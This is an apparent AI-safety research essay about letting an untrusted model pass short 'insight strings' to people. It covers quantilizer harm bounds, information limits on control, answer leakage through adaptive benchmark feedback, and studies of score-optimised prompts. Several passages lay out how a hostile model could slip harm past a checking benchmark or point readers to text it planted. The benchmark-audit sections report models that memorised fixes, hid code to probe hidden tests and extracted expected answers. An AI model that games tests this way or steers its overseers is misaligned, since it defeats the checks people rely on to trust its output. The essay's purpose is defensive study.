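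Independence is a convenient assumption and may well be wrong. A string could recommend a method that solves the benchmark problems but introduces a security flaw wherever people use it. The benchmark would not filter out such a string, because the useful method is itself harmful. If most harmful messages instead work by misleading people about the field, the benchmark could filter out more of them than independence implies, since false claims would tend to lower the score.

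Nobody has measured f or g. People could estimate g automatically by generating random fluent strings and running the benchmark on each. If g were one in a million, they would need about three million strings for a 95% chance of finding at least one useful string, and a 1,000-question benchmark would require three billion answers. Measuring f is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that f is below one in a billion, someone would have to judge about three billion strings and find no harmful ones. They would also have to recognise harm from an AI that may understand its readers better than they do. f also depends on who reads the messages and what those readers can do.

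### Letting a trusted source write the candidates

One way to avoid measuring f over all possible messages is to have a source that people already trust write the candidates. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks the actions such a source might take by expected score, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random. At q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q shrinks it gets closer to always picking the action with the highest expected score. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, summarises her results.

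Let D(s) be the probability that the trusted source writes string s, and Q(s) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards some strings and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but never by more than a factor of 1/q:

Q(s) ≤ D(s)/q.

If h(s) is the harm that string s does, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(s)h(s) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(s)h(s).

So the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted source. It reaches that limit when all the harmful strings are among the best-scoring ones. With q = 1/1,024, the multiplier is 1,024, so if one in a billion of the source's messages is harmful, at most about one in a million of the quantilizer's messages is harmful.

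People can use this bound without knowing which strings are harmful or why, but they need to know roughly how harmful the source is on average, and a small error there can matter a lot. Suppose harm is measured in the same units as the score. If the source's messages do 0.01 points of harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 could do up to 10.24 points of harm. A score gain of 15 points would still guarantee a net benefit of at least 4.76. If the average harm were 0.02 points, the quantilizer could do up to 20.48 points of harm, and the same gain would no longer guarantee a net benefit.

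The counting argument also covers a version of the insight-string scheme in which a trusted source writes 1,024 strings and the untrusted model only picks one. Its choice carries ten bits. Even if the model always picks the most harmful string, that string can't do more harm than all 1,024 combined, so the average harm is at most 1,024 times that of one string from the trusted source. People therefore don't have to trust the model to choose at random or to prefer strings that score well. In the argument's terms, 1/q equals 2^k and f is measured over the trusted source's messages.

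When the untrusted model writes freely, the multiplier depends on how likely the trusted source was to write the same string. A string the source would have written once in 2^74 attempts has a multiplier of about 2 × 10^22. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) covers the extreme case in its restatement of Taylor's theorems. If a strategy can take an action the trusted source never takes, nothing limits the harm it might do. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so the multiplier would rarely be infinite in practice, but a limit of 10^22 times the source's usual harm is no protection.

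This is a serious problem for the scheme, because the most valuable insight is one that no trusted source would have come up with. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 can find something about as good as the best idea in a thousand. That could be valuable if the trusted source is a group of mathematicians, but it isn't superhuman insight. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a language model as the source and concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful than its underlying model.

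Carey also tested quantilization in three simple computer games where the score given to the program differed from what its designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopper earned points for leaning forward, but the real aim was to keep moving without falling over. Programs that maximised the given score did badly at the real task in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of runs also clearly beat plain imitation of human play in the hopper game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only case in which the theory offered a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is therefore too generous. The games provide little evidence about written advice, but they do show that copying only the best runs by a flawed score can be worse than copying all of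 them.

Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which matters to anyone who wants many strings. If the untrusted model makes ten choices of ten bits each, the multiplier for harm that depends on all ten together can be 1,024^10, or 2^100. If each string does its harm separately, the harms add up instead of multiplying. The forum encyclopedia page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design people could build. For insight strings, it is probably most useful for showing how much safety people lose by letting the untrusted model write them.

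### Short strings that point to long texts

A string can lead its reader to far more information than it contains. Suppose a reader has a library of 10 million books. A 24-bit number can identify any one of them, and a fluent English string of seven tokens carries about that much information. A book of 100,000 words has roughly 600,000 characters, so by Shannon's estimate it contains about 600,000 bits. The 24 bits from the untrusted model therefore lead the reader to about 25,000 times as much information.

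In algorithmic information theory, the measure for this is the conditional description length K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that outputs text x when given y as input. If y is the library and x is one of its books, K(x | y) is about 24 bits plus a short instruction to fetch the book. If y is empty, it is closer to 600,000 bits. The measure is useful for thinking about the problem, but nobody can calculate it exactly. It also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant number of bits. That constant is negligible for a whole book but could be larger than an entire insight string.

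People's memories work like the library in this respect. A mathematician who reads the four words "Try a generating function" recalls a technique that turns a sequence of numbers into the coefficients of a power series and then uses algebra on the series. Someone who has never studied the subject learns almost nothing from them. The scheme needs strings like this, which remind an expert of a method that nobody had thought to apply.

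Harmful messages also get shorter as readers know more. Explaining to a stranger how to disable a laboratory's safety system might take several pages, but the engineer who built it might need only the name of one component. The length at which messages become dangerous therefore depends on the reader. It is probably lowest for experts with access to important systems, who are often also the people who could do most with a real insight.

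The safety of a short string depends heavily on who wrote the text it points to. If the library is fixed and the untrusted model had no part in writing it, the model can only choose among existing books. The counting argument still applies, with f as the fraction of books that would do serious harm if this reader opened them now. But if the model can put text somewhere the reader might look, the length limit achieves nothing. A 20-token string could contain the address of a web page of any length that an earlier copy of the model wrote.

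A filter that rejects web addresses wouldn't fully solve this, because a string can also contain an unusual phrase that leads to the page through a search engine. A stronger rule would let readers look things up only in a copy of the literature that is older than the untrusted model. This would be inconvenient, and readers would have to follow the rule even when they seemed to need a newer source to understand a string.

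Counting tokens is also a crude way to measure the string itself. A random 13-digit number carries about 43 bits, while a proverb the reader can complete after three words carries almost nothing from the fourth word on. A better bit budget would be based on how surprising the string is to its particular reader, log₂(1/P(s | y)), where y is everything the reader knows. A trusted language model could estimate this roughly if people put the question and the reader's background into its context. A cap on the estimate would limit how much the untrusted model can choose, but not how much text the reader goes on to read when the string points to something else, so people would also need a rule about what strings may point to.

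### How much control a few bits give

In engineering, a controller is a device that acts on a system to bring it into a desired state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can do with a given amount of information. They measured control by the reduction in the system's entropy, which is how many bits of uncertainty about its state the controller removes. Their result is

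ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_open is the largest reduction in uncertainty a controller can achieve without observing the system. I(X; C) is the information it gathers about the system's state X, and ΔH_closed is the reduction it achieves using that information. Each bit the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller can leave the switch alone or flip it. Without looking, it can't make either position more likely, so the uncertainty remains at one bit. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can remove that bit of uncertainty by flipping the switch only when it is at 1, so that it always ends at 0.

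The theorem implies that a ten-bit string can remove at most ten bits of a reader's uncertainty, but that can be enough to save decades of work. Suppose a research group has 1,024 equally promising approaches to a problem, only one of which works. If each takes a month to test, the group will need about 43 years on average to find the right one. A model that knows the answer can identify it in ten bits, or about three fluent tokens. This is probably the best argument that very short strings could be worth reading.

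The theorem also applies to a hostile model that tries to steer the world through its strings. A string of k bits can reflect at most k bits of the model's information about its readers and their situation. Adapting the string to circumstances can therefore add at most k bits of influence beyond what one fixed message would achieve. This is a real handicap in unstable systems, such as the chaotic systems Touchette and Lloyd consider, in which small uncertainties grow at each step. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, a controller has to gather at least one new bit per step just to stop it from growing. A string written on Monday can't be adjusted for what happens on Tuesday. But a string that persuades people to install a program can get around this, because the program can collect new information every day.

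The length of a message does not limit ΔH_open. If the research group would follow any instruction it received, the message "work on approach 7" would remove all ten bits of uncertainty about what the group does next, and the model could send it without knowing anything about the group. How much control a fixed message gives depends on how readers react to it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also wouldn't apply to most people who want many strings. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes it as a result about a single action, and notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended it to other measures of cost. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, left controllers with memory and learning for future research.

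Entropy also doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. Suppose a hospital can't decide between two treatments, one of which would kill a thousand patients. If it tossed a coin, the expected number of deaths would be 500. If it asked a hostile model and followed the answer, all thousand would die. The model would have sent only one bit, the same as for a trivial choice between two options.

The counting argument gives the same result with the right value of f. The hospital's question has two answers and one of them is disastrous, so f is 1/2 and the expected number of harmful messages is 2 × 1/2 = 1. A value like one in a billion makes sense only for messages that readers aren't already prepared to act on. Once people have narrowed a dangerous decision to a few options and are waiting for advice, even the shortest message can cause harm.

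## Could the string raise the score by giving away the test's answers?

A commenter on sudo's write-up objected that the untrusted model could work out the hidden answers and write a string that makes the checking model produce them. The string wouldn't have to look like a list of answers, because language models react to odd inputs in ways that an attacker can exploit. The loop could also find such a string by accident if it tried enough of them. sudo replied that people don't have to show the untrusted model the questions, and that a short string often can't encode all the correct answers.

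The string doesn't need to contain the whole answer key to raise the score. A key for 1,000 questions with four options each takes 2,000 bits, and 20 tokens hold at most 340. But in the running example, the string only has to lift the score from 40% to 55%, which takes far fewer bits than the full key.

### How few bits it takes to fake a gain

The obvious way to cheat is to spell out the answers to the first 250 questions. The checking model would have got 100 of those right anyway, so the string adds 150 correct answers, which is the whole gain. But spelling out 250 answers takes 500 bits, which is still more than 20 tokens can hold.

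Exploiting luck takes fewer bits than giving away the answers. Even a useless string slightly changes which questions the checking model gets right. An untrusted model that knew the answers and could predict these changes would pick the string that happened to score highest. Suppose a test has ten questions and the checking model averages four correct answers. A useless string has about a 1.2% chance of producing eight or more. Seven bits allow a choice of 128 strings, so there is roughly an 80% chance that at least one of them scores that well.

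For longer tests, the calculation uses the relative entropy, which measures how surprising each question makes a score of p1 when the true accuracy is p0:

D(p1‖p0) = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

Suppose a string contains no insight, so the checking model gets each of N independent questions right with probability p0. The chance of a score of p1 or higher is then at most exp(−N × D). There are 2^k strings of k bits, and the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

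P(some k-bit string fakes the gain) ≤ 2^k × exp(−N × D(p1‖p0)).

For a rise from 40% to 55%, D is about 0.0457 nats, or 0.066 bits. A benchmark of 1,000 questions therefore gives about 66 bits of protection, and each bit of choice the untrusted model has removes one. If the model has 50 bits of choice, the chance that any string fakes the gain is at most about 1 in 60,000. At 66 bits the bound reaches 1 and becomes useless. The bound is slightly pessimistic, and an exact calculation moves this point to about 70 bits. Twenty tokens of fluent English carry roughly 74 bits, just over the limit. A 340-bit string is far over it, and people would need more than 5,000 questions to rule out a faked gain.

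This is a worst case. Real strings probably change the answers to only some of the questions, which would make faking harder. The untrusted model also has to find the lucky string, which would take about 1.2 × 10^21 attempts on average by trial and error. So sudo's point about hiding the questions matters more than the point about length, because a model without access to the questions can't use its own answers to shorten the search.

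### How large the test has to be

A related guarantee doesn't depend on the baseline score. Call a string's true accuracy the score that the checking model would get with it on an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − d, no k-bit string has a measured score that exceeds its true accuracy by more than

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2N)).

The table applies both formulas with a 1% chance of failure.

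| Bits of choice | Questions needed to rule out a faked 15-point gain | Possible inflation on 1,000 questions | Possible inflation on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 7.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 400 | 9.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 74 | 1,200 | 16.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 340 | 5,300 | 34.7 points | 11.0 points |

With 5,300 questions, people could conclude only that a 340-bit string's 15-point gain didn't come entirely from leaked answers. To show that at least half of the gain was real, they would need about 21,000 questions.

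Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied this formula to prompts for CLIP, an image classifier that people steer with a short description of each class. Their search built the descriptions one token at a time from a vocabulary of 49,408, picking tokens by how well they did on the training images. Picking tokens this way risks fitting only the training images, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the prompts' error rate was 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on new ones. The formula guaranteed an error rate of at most 12.8% on new images.

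They also gave some of the training images random labels. If prompts could easily encode answers, the search should have found prompts that reproduced the wrong labels. Instead, accuracy on the training images fell together with accuracy on new ones. This is good evidence that an ordinary search doesn't easily encode answers in short prompts, but weaker evidence about a very capable model that is trying to. The guarantee, however, covers every prompt of a given length, whatever the motive behind it, provided there are enough images. With only 20 images per class, it limited the error on CIFAR-10 to 167.5%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%.

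Akinwande and colleagues got tighter guarantees by using a language model to assign each prompt a probability P(s). They then replaced k ln 2 with −ln P(s) and made small changes to the other terms. For hand-written prompts on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, this lowered the guaranteed error from 44.8% to 31.9%. The true error was 25.6%. People could do the same with insight strings by requiring a larger gain from improbable strings instead of discarding them all. This would leave some room for ideas that sound strange.

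Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that this method gives no useful guarantee when a test has fewer than about 1,000 examples. They tried to improve it by telling the language model what the task was before it rated the prompts. The task was to recognise hate speech, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the classifier. A search that rewarded only accuracy produced a long definition of hate speech that carried about 120 bits. Its error was 8.7% during the search but 14.1% on new examples. A search that also penalised improbable prompts produced "Is this hate speech?", which carried about 25 bits. Its error was 13.1% during the search and 11.2% on new examples. The search used at most 160 examples per prompt, so chance could explain some of this difference. Even the best guarantee was an error of at most 46.8%, only slightly below the 50% expected from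 tossing a coin.

All these guarantees assume that the checking model has never seen the test. Akinwande and colleagues state this assumption and admit that they couldn't verify it for CLIP, whose training data is not public. The assumption is critical for insight strings because, if the checking model has memorised the questions and their solutions, a few words could prompt it to recall them. The answers would then come from the model's memory and not from the string, so counting the string's bits would be pointless.

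### What each score gives away

People can hide the questions from the untrusted model, but rewarding it for the score gain still gives it some information about the test. An exact score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so each score can reveal up to ten bits.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how an attacker can get a high score in a competition using only the scores of its earlier guesses. Entrants guess a list of hidden yes-or-no labels and see how many they got right. The attacker submits many random lists and keeps those that score above half. For each label, it then chooses the majority answer from the lists it kept. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than not on the scored labels, and the vote combines these slight advantages. In their simulation, the public score used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The attacker's final list did much better than chance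 on those 4,000, but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

An untrusted model couldn't copy this attack directly, because 20 tokens are too few to specify 4,000 votes. Training might produce a slower version by repeatedly rewarding phrases that happen to suit one test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a general limit on this sort of leak in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If an analyst has received b bits about a data set, the chance that the next result is misleading rises by a factor of at most 2^b. If the untrusted model has no other information about the 1,000 questions, six exact scores give it about 60 bits, so the chance that its next string fakes the 15-point gain is at most 1.5%. A seventh score would raise this limit above 100%, so it would no longer guarantee anything.

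A training run would use thousands of scores. After that many, only the string's length can protect people, because a k-bit string is one of 2^k strings however much its author knows about the test. The protection depends on the smaller of the number of scores and the string's length in bits, and with 340-bit strings and 1,000 questions, neither is small enough.

The obvious response is to reveal less. SparseValidate, one of the methods Dwork and colleagues propose, answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden test, such as whether accuracy reached a certain level. If the loop reports only whether each string passed, the model gets the same answer every time until the first pass, so it has nothing to adapt to. Up to that point, testing a thousand strings is no more dangerous than testing a thousand that the model wrote in advance. Each pass then reveals about ten bits, since it could have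 come on any of the thousand strings.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, reveals somewhat more. It reports a new score only if the score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the loop starts at 40% and the margin is five points, the Ladder can report at most two improvements before a string exceeds 55%. Over a thousand strings, the model could receive about a million different sequences of feedback before that point, which is only 20 bits. By the counting argument in Blum and Hardt's proof, the chance that any of the thousand strings produces a false gain of this size is less than one in a billion. If the model received exact scores instead, the same 1,000 questions could safely support only six.

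Copies of the untrusted model could weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that when entrants hold several accounts, the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a hundred copies each had their own Ladder and could pool what they learned, people might need a hundred times as many questions. They could avoid this by making all the copies share one Ladder.

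Feedback this sparse is also a poor training signal, because most strings get the same response. People could train the model with exact scores on a set of practice questions and guard only the final test. Thresholdout, the other method from Dwork and colleagues, works along these lines:

1. It compares the score on the practice questions with the score on the hidden ones.
2. If the two are close, it returns the practice score. The analyst could have calculated this already, so the only news is that the scores agree.
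3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with some random noise and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For a tolerance of 15 points, 1,000 strings, a budget of ten and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formal guarantee requires nearly eight million hidden questions. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants for the theorem over tight ones, so fewer questions would probably be enough, but there would be no proof of that.

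### Writing new questions

A much simpler remedy is to write the test after the untrusted model has committed to its string. The model can't tailor a string to questions that don't exist yet, so the factor of 2^k disappears. One hundred new questions reduce the chance of a faked 15-point gain to about 1%. A reused test would need 5,300 questions to give the same assurance about a 340-bit string. If the model commits to a thousand strings at once, about 250 new questions are enough for all of them. Once people report the scores, the questions are no longer new, and the limits on reuse apply.

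Using new questions works only if the model can't predict them. For example, if people write a test each week by turning recent changes to public software into exercises, a model that knows the software well might guess what the next test will contain.

Something close to this has already happened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. For one problem, the hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hadn't seen the tests during the task, but it recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced this parameter, and it reasoned that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

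New questions can also share quirks with old ones. Imagine a multiple-choice benchmark on which the longest option is correct 55% of the time. Given the string "Choose the longest option", any checking model that follows the instruction would score 55%. Testing on ten thousand new questions by the same writers would confirm the gain, because the rule works on their questions. This is the same problem as the snow rule in the husky example. The statistical guarantees cover how well a string works on more questions of the same kind, whether it works through insight or through a quirk of the writers.

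The untrusted model might be able to find such a rule without seeing any of the questions. Another commenter on sudo's post pointed out that guessing how people built the benchmark could be enough. Some of these rules might also look plausible to human readers. "Choose the longest option" is obviously a trick, but "Check the boundary cases first" could be good advice, or could work only because question writers like boundary cases.

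A different test might help here, though a larger one doesn't. People could have a second group write open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones, and keep only strings that raise the score on both tests. The two groups may still share some habits, especially if they learned the subject from the same textbooks. Even so, this is probably the most useful check people can add before they read a string, and it takes little effort compared with the benefit.

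### How robust benchmarks have turned out to be

sudo's answer to these objections was to use robust benchmarks on which a high score would be interesting. Programming looks like a good place to find them, because a computer can run the checking model's code and mark it automatically. Companies also have strong reasons to get these tests right. What they found in 2026 is discouraging.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix an earlier benchmark. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people on each, and kept 500. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation",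 but that name wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

That 35.5% is about 49 problems, or nearly a tenth of the benchmark. A string that helped the checking model guess such names could raise its score by up to ten points without making the model a better programmer.

The audit also shows that very little prompting can bring out memorised answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when GPT-5 gave it only the problem's identifier. If models like these served as the checking model, a string might raise the score just by prompting them to recall memorised answers.

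OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgement, classified 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers classified 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

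These figures can't all reflect good programming. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. By the pipeline's lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers saw as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others require a model to guess what the tests check for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

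The audits came from a company whose own models are scored on these tests, and the first one looked mainly at problems that models failed. They don't give a failure rate for benchmarks in general. But the tests were widely used, and in both cases the flaws went unnoticed while companies competed over the scores. In the insight-string loop, a capable model would be searching for such flaws, perhaps without being told to.

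The checking model can also attack the test directly. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

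| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

One marking decision changes the result by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, partly because the test set has too few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

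For insight strings, the most important part of METR's account may be its belief that the instructions around a task, and their exact wording, can affect how often a model cheats. An insight string adds to those instructions. A seven-word string such as "Inspect the test environment before you begin" sounds like sensible engineering advice, but it could raise a checking model's score by leading it to the answers, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. People could prevent this by using tests in which the checking model only writes an answer and has no access to the software that marks it, but they would lose many realistic programming tasks. If they keep those tasks, they have to detect cheating and mark it as failure, which means examining how the checking model got each answer as well as whether it was right.

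## What do strings chosen to raise a model's score contain?

Even if the test is fixed so that a string can't carry hidden answers and the checking model can't cheat, a string might still raise the score when people can learn nothing from it. Gwern raised this worry about adversarial gibberish. In an ordinary adversarial attack, a program searches for an input that makes a model misbehave, and it usually finds nonsense text or a few altered pixels, which are useless to people.

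Besides recommending robust benchmarks, sudo replied that attackers generally want something the model could do anyway. A vision model can already output "cat", so an attack only has to make it do so at the wrong moment, whereas no odd phrase should let a model solve problems that are beyond it. This seems right, but an odd phrase could still raise a model's score by making it use its abilities more reliably. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three can improve a lot without learning anything.

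A score gain can therefore come from new knowledge, a reminder or a trigger. New knowledge is something the checking model didn't know and couldn't easily have worked out. A reminder gets it to use something it already knew. A trigger changes its behavior regardless of what the words mean. Reminders can still be valuable. "Try a generating function" and "Check your arithmetic" are both reminders, but only the first could help a mathematician who was stuck.

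### Readable hints from a stronger model

The closest thing to a test of the insight-string loop is a side experiment in *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper about mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote ten "abstractions" (concise pieces of advice in plain English) for each of 37 tasks, such as recognising phishing websites, hate speech or poisonous mushrooms. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, then took a test on each task with and without the advice.

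GPT-4o-mini averaged 50% on its own, 68% with an average abstraction and 80% with the best of the ten. The 18-point average gain is good evidence that a stronger model can write readable text that helps a weaker one on a whole set of questions. But the average abstraction lowered the score on six of the 37 tasks. In predicting whether water is safe to drink, accuracy fell from 65% to 38%.

The 80% figure deserves less weight because Qu and colleagues picked the best abstraction for each task by its score on the same test. Most of the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests tests of about 20 questions. If all ten abstractions for a task were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would still beat the average by about 14 points by luck, and the actual difference was 12 points.

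Some of the gains may also have little to do with insight. One of the largest average gains was on a task that asks for the variety of a dried bean, where GPT-4o-mini went from 0% to 51%. A model that gets every question wrong may not know which labels the test accepts, and an abstraction that listed them would greatly raise its score. The list would count as new knowledge even though it wouldn't teach a botanist anything about beans.

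In RLAD's main experiments, on mathematics, each abstraction is for a single problem. To produce the first abstractions, a model attempts a problem several times, and a stronger model summarises what was useful in the attempts. One abstraction, for a problem about the divisors of 2025, begins "Model subsets of divisors by their exponent vectors" and then explains the idea with a small example. To check for leaked answers, Qu and colleagues gave a model each abstraction without its problem, and the model never produced the answer in 16 attempts. This check would miss an encoded answer, or a hint that gives away most of the solution.

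On two sets of school-level word problems, abstractions helped consistently only when o4-mini wrote them, they were long and detailed, and the solver was good enough at following instructions. Qu and colleagues give examples of abstractions that are too short to be informative, including a 59-word hint to think about the difference in speed between a train and a man. That is about four times as long as the 15-word insight string in the running example. The hint is also vague, so its shortness may not be the only problem. The eight-word opening sentence of the divisor abstraction contains the main idea, but nobody seems to have tested sentences like it alone.

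### What training for the score did to the hints

RLAD then trains two models together. One writes abstractions, and its reward is the success rate of the other, a small solver called Qwen3-1.7B. The solver earns a reward for correct answers only on problems that come with an abstraction, so it has to learn to use the abstractions.

On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the trained solver scored 38.0% alone and 42.5% with an average abstraction. Another copy of the solver, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no abstractions, scored 37.9% alone and 34.9% with them. A checking model not trained to use advice could therefore fail to benefit from a real insight, and the loop would then discard the string.

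The abstractions also helped o4-mini, whose score rose from 80.4% to 85.8%. This makes it less likely that the two small models had developed a code that only they understood. The test isn't fully independent, though, because the abstraction writer began by imitating abstractions from o4-mini, which may have made its abstractions unusually easy for o4-mini to use.

Training also changed the content of the abstractions. Qu and colleagues used a language model to sort them into warnings, promising starting points, shortcuts that rely on an insight, and procedures that a solver can follow blindly. After training, a noticeably larger share were procedures of this last kind, as one would expect from a reward for correct answers, since a small model can use a procedure more easily than an idea. Rewarding the untrusted model for score gains might also produce procedures. Some would be worth having,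 but they aren't the understanding that sudo wanted.

### Longer prompts and playbooks

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from an AI system's instructions and improves them automatically. A language model reads records of failed and successful attempts, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The program tests each new version on a few tasks and keeps it if the score improves. It then builds on any version that does best on at least one task, so the search doesn't get stuck on a single idea.

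People can read the resulting prompts, and other models can use them. Prompts that GEPA developed using only Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on six benchmarks from 53.0% to 62.0%. This is a stronger test of transfer than RLAD's because the two models come from different companies. But the prompts went from a weaker model to a stronger one, and the insight-string scheme needs the reverse.

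About half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires a system to look up several documents before it answers. The score on HotpotQA rose by 27.7 points, while the scores on the two mathematics benchmarks rose by only 3.3 and 1.1. A GEPA prompt for one step of the HotpotQA system, developed with GPT-4.1 mini, explains in more than 300 words that the second search should look for whatever the first one missed. The original prompt was a single line that named the inputs and the output. Much of the improvement probably came from explaining the task properly, which is useful but doesn't require superhuman ability.

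Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agentic Context Engineering* and let the text grow. Their system, ACE, builds a "playbook" of short entries, each with a strategy, a fact or a common mistake. One model attempts tasks, a second draws lessons from the attempts and a third adds the lessons to the playbook. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, the average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated apps, rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. Four models improved with ACE, but each built its own playbook, so we can't tell from this whether one model can use another's.

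The table lists the main results. People could read the text in every case.

| Text and test | Model that produced the text | Model that took the test | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractions from Qu and colleagues, 37 tasks | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 68% |
| Abstractions from Qu and colleagues, AIME 2025 | A model trained with the solver | Qwen3-1.7B after training | 38.0% | 42.5% |
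| Prompts from Agrawal and colleagues, six benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 62.0% |
| Prompts from Agrawal and colleagues, six benchmarks | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 65.2% |
| Playbook from Zhang and colleagues, AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.4% |

ACE also offers a hint about whether a stronger writer helps. Zhang and colleagues varied the model that draws the lessons and kept DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other two roles. The task was to label terms in financial documents, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without a playbook. The score rose to 76.6% with lessons from a much weaker model, 78.3% with lessons from DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, and 78.5% with lessons from the stronger GPT-5.1. If the playbooks had depended on insights that only a stronger model could provide, GPT-5.1 should have made more difference. The lessons seem to come mostly from practice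 at the task. Results might differ in a harder field, since labelling financial terms leaves limited room for insight.

In another experiment, they told the model that draws the lessons to give harmful advice at regular intervals. When one lesson in five was harmful, the score was still 76.1%, compared with 70.7% without a playbook. The score fell below that baseline, to 66.7%, only when every lesson was harmful. The system may have filtered out some of the bad advice before it reached the playbook. Even so, this is a practical example of a problem with the insight-string loop, where the overall score can be good even if the writer gives a lot of bad advice.

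These texts are all much longer than an insight string, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they have to be. The paper warns of "brevity bias", the tendency of automatic methods to produce short, generic instructions that leave out details a model needs. In one case, an earlier system had built up a context of 18,282 tokens, with which the model scored 66.7%. When the system rewrote the context in 122 tokens, the score dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model got with no added context. This one case doesn't prove that short texts can't help, and the short text was a summary of the longer context, not a string chosen for its effect on the score. Zhang and colleagues also accept that some tasks need only a single reusable rule, such as the Game of 24, a number puzzle with a fixed strategy.

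Newer work hasn't moved towards shorter texts. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes contexts of between 1,500 and 86,000 tokens, so even the shortest is 75 times as long as a 20-token string. It reports that its contexts lose 4–7% less performance than those of earlier methods when they move from a strong model to a weak one, which implies that such moves usually reduce performance.

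### Prompts that work but make no sense

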